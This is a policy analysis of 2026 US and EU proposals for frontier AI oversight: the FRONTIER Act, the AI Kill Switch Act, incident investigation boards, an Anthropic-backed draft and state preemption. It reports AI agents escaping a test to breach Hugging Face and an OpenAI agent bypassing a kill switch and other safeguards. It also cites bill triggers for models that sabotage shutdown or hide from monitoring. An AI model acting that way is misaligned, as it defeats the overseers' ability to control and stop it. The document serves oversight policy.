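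Illinois has also enacted SB 315, a law on the most advanced models. The main threat to all three state laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt at preemption through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

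The state laws are fairly modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, finds that the toughest state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. Companies have little reason to oppose a rule they already follow, which should help it last, but such a rule also changes less.

The EU has postponed some of its AI rules before they took effect. Most duties for companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the system. Separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply.

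The White House accord asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". At a hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis, so a commerce secretary could close or redirect it without a new law. A June 2026 House draft bill would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Congress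 set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, so this would be a large increase if the appropriations committees provided the money.

### Text written before the attack

Some of the federal text is older than the July attack. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft's safety plans, audits every six months and definition of catastrophic risk. The draft also set deadlines for reporting incidents. These provisions appear to draw on the state laws, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

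As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped the previous morning, less than a day after OpenAI's disclosure. It cites its definitions by letter although they are numbered, so the drafters had not finished tidying it.

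The AI Kill Switch Act appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors had probably started work earlier, since two days is very little time to write a detailed bill. In their announcement, they cited the Hugging Face attack, but also Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which the Commerce Department had restricted access to in June. The July attack mostly gave existing ideas a better chance of becoming law, as the drug poisonings of 1937 did for the bill then before Congress.

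### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and it places more duties on larger companies. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has. For a "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed organization must also judge whether the company has reduced the risk enough.

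The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its conduct posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

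Preemption is the most disputed part. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Supporters want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in each state. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the June draft that stopping states from acting would be "a generational mistake".

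Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December. Lau and colleagues also report, citing Politico, that her outline would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

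Unusually, the June draft would have ended both its audits and its freeze on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have wanted to keep the freeze and safety groups would have wanted to keep the audits, so both would have had a reason to push for renewal on time. Congress renews the FDA's user fees on time for much the same reason. If Congress had still missed the three-year deadline, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal audits stopped.

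### The kill switch bill and standards for agents

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would cover a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

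The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency orders after certain incidents. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the triggers, which include a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, one that hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Orders would have to be proportionate. The department could tell a company to limit access, cut computing power or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown, and the company would carry out the order itself. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

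Lieu argues that companies have no legal obligation to maintain a way to turn their systems off. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including Carson's, which opposed the June draft over state law. But a kill switch may not work. In one of this year's incidents, an OpenAI agent did not respond to one and bypassed several other safeguards before staff stopped it manually, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

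The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder. Its sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for finding agents on a network, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) says the guidelines would cover both government and corporate networks. They would mostly help organizations that find an unwanted agent on their systems, as Hugging Face did.

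### Two designs for an investigations board

Two bills would create a body to investigate major incidents. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced one of them, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. The board could not make rules or assign legal blame, and it would need a majority vote of its members to open an investigation.

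Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wants a separate agency instead. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board that would have subpoena power and be required to publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses and could examine failures of government oversight.

Markey's version of the board could criticize the government more freely. Under the kill switch bill, Homeland Security would issue its emergency orders through CISA, so a board inside CISA could have to judge its own agency's decisions. Congress made the transport accident board independent for the same reason. But a unit inside an existing agency costs less and can start sooner, and the ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties.

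### The Anthropic-backed draft

In the autumn, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The government could act before the harm happened, although some headlines suggested otherwise.

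Under a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report a dangerous AI model to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could stop one on its own authority, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

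Anthropic calls these policies sensible and says they follow the *Advanced AI Framework* it published in June, but the two don't match exactly. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) treats court approval as one option among several and suggests the government might act provisionally in an emergency. It also says Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as its own proposals. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* objects that the thresholds are high and that a company the law would regulate helped write it. None of this year's breaches came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

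In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risk. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any not passed by 3 January must start again. Lieu wants a vote on the kill switch bill first and says in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that Congress can pass it in the remaining weeks.

### Would they have covered the July attack?

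An incident rule should at least cover the incident that prompted it. The next table applies the definitions in five texts to the attack on Hugging Face, assuming each text had been in force and OpenAI's models were large enough to qualify.

| Text | What a company must report | Would it have covered the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or deception of the developer outside a test designed to produce it | Probably not |
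| Anthropic's June framework | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or deception outside such a test | Probably not |
| Kill switch bill | Loss of control of a system sold to others, outside structured testing | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act | Any loss of control of a covered model | Probably |

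Three of the five texts would probably not have covered the breach, because nobody was hurt or because it began in a test. Exempting tests is useful because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and having to report it every time would discourage them from looking. But the exemption should end once a model reaches a computer outside the test.

The FRONTIER Act does better because it counts any loss of control, without requiring an injury. But its list of definitions does not explain the term, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents were doing what the test asked, only in the wrong place.

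### Assembling a regime

One law could combine the strongest parts of these proposals. It would use the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident, but define "loss of control" and include any breach of an outside system. The June draft gave companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counting from the day OpenAI recognized its agents' role, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. The combined law could require a short first notice within 72 hours and a full report later.

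The reports should go to the states as well as the federal government. The June draft required this, and the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. The duty to report should also start on a fixed date. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but only once CISA had written the detailed rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and postponed the rules to 2026.

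Markey's board is the better model for investigations, with subpoenas, public findings and near-miss reports. Its scope may need to be wider, because the bill concentrates on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may not count as either.

Officials' power to act could combine the kill switch bill's graduated orders with an idea from Anthropic's framework. Officials could issue an emergency order immediately, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would be faster than asking a judge first and would limit the damage if an official acted in bad faith.

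Funding is the least developed part of the published proposals. Anthropic's framework suggests a common industry fund, so that evaluators do not depend on the company they judge. The later draft reportedly lets each company pay its own evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A levy with no end date on large developers could pay for the evaluators, the investigations board and the standards centre. Congress could still divert the money, as it did with the prevention fund, but the levy's supporters would not have to win a new vote every year.

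The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its coverage thresholds every two years, but the official in charge may only raise them. Anthropic's framework proposes yearly reviews and a possible switch from training cost to measured capability. A lasting law would let the regulator raise or lower the thresholds. It should also keep the FRONTIER Act's provision requiring the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology has made the evaluator's methods obsolete. Finally, it should leave stronger state laws in place, as Trahan's November outline does.

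### Four shocks

The table below gives a judgement of how each part of this regime would fare under four kinds of trouble.

| Part | Hostile administration | Appropriations gap | Adverse court ruling | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to federal and state officials | Survives through the states | Survives | Mostly survives | Weakened |
| Investigations board | Fails | Survives if the levy pays for it | Weakened | Survives |
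| Emergency orders | Fails | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Evaluators paid by the industry fund | Weakened | Survives | Mostly survives | Weakened |
| Yearly revision | Fails | Delayed | Weakened | Survives if used |
| Stronger state laws | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives | Weakened |

A president who dislikes the AI incident rules could leave them unenforced. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden had created by executive order, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, but after Trump v. Slaughter the president could probably dismiss its members and leave their seats empty. The FRONTIER Act's new under secretary for AI security would be even easier to control, because the commerce secretary would appoint that person without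 a Senate vote.

Duties that apply directly to companies would be more likely to last. If the under secretary licensed no evaluators, the assessments of very large developers would stop. But large developers would still have to publish safety plans and hire auditors every year, because those duties begin a year after enactment whether or not the government has written its rules. States that received incident reports could still act on them under their own laws.

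An administration could also use emergency powers to punish a company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump banned federal agencies from using the company's products, and the defence secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked both measures in March, finding that they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", as FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports. A law that let officials order shutdowns without prompt court review would make such disputes more dangerous for companies.

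The executive branch can stop a model without any of these bills. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The Anthropic-backed draft would bar other agencies from stopping a model independently. That would also protect a competitor that had offended a different president, though critics may see it as Anthropic protecting itself.

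During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, CISA planned to keep only about a third of its staff at work. A 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired the day before the shutdown began, and Congress did not restore it until November. In another shutdown, companies would still owe their incident reports, but few federal officials would be there to read them. Emergency orders could continue if the AI incident law let the necessary staff keep working. The levy would protect the board and the evaluators only if the law let them spend it without a yearly appropriation.

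**An adverse court ruling.** Companies could challenge a duty to publish safety information as forced speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. That objection is weaker against factual reports of a break-in, and weaker still against confidential reports to a regulator. A court could also read "loss of control" narrowly if Congress did not define it. A severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

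Litigation can cause confusion before a dispute is settled if courts rule differently. Judge Lin's order protected Anthropic, but a federal appeals panel in Washington refused to halt the Pentagon's restrictions on the company. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* says the differing rulings could send the dispute to the Supreme Court. An emergency order that several courts could review might cause the same confusion, so the choice of a single court in Anthropic's draft is sensible, even if the draft's thresholds are not.

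**A technical change.** Better training methods will let developers build dangerous models below any fixed compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold can only go up. The kill switch bill's limit in dollars would age even faster. A current AI chip performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys:

(100,000,000 ÷ 2) × 1.4 × 10^18 = 7 × 10^25 operations

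If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and models that used to qualify no longer do, although the models themselves haven't changed.

The kill switch bill also covers only systems that a company runs for its customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot shut it down. Nor would the bill cover models that a company uses only internally, for instance to help build the next model. An investigations board would handle these problems best, because it studies what happened and needs no threshold to do so.

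A company's liability for harm does not depend on who is in office, funding from Congress or a compute threshold. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue them, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits would add little after a breach like July's, which caused no injuries, but if the company could pay, they could matter a great deal after a worse one.

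### The case against building it now

When the heads of the main AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said only that Congress should not rush. Since Trump could veto a bill, any rules passed before 2029 will probably need his support.

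A better argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to do some of what the bills require. Anthropic's framework describes evaluating advanced AI as a young discipline and says no mature group of independent evaluators exists. Licensing evaluators in 2027 could give legal standing to methods that soon stop working. The next incident may also be unlike the July attack. A law written for agents that escape from cyber tests might not cover a model that gives bad medical advice to millions of people or helps someone make a weapon.

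Some people who want stricter control also object to acting now. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. If Congress passes a weak law that overrides the states, companies will have a reason to defend it against anything stronger. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and a new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all development of the most advanced AI. In their view, an incident regime makes it easier to continue development that should stop.

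These objections are strongest against licensing evaluators and overriding state law, and both could wait. They are weaker against incident reports and an investigations board, which would produce the evidence that people on every side say is missing. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Public attention is another reason to act soon, before it fades. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.
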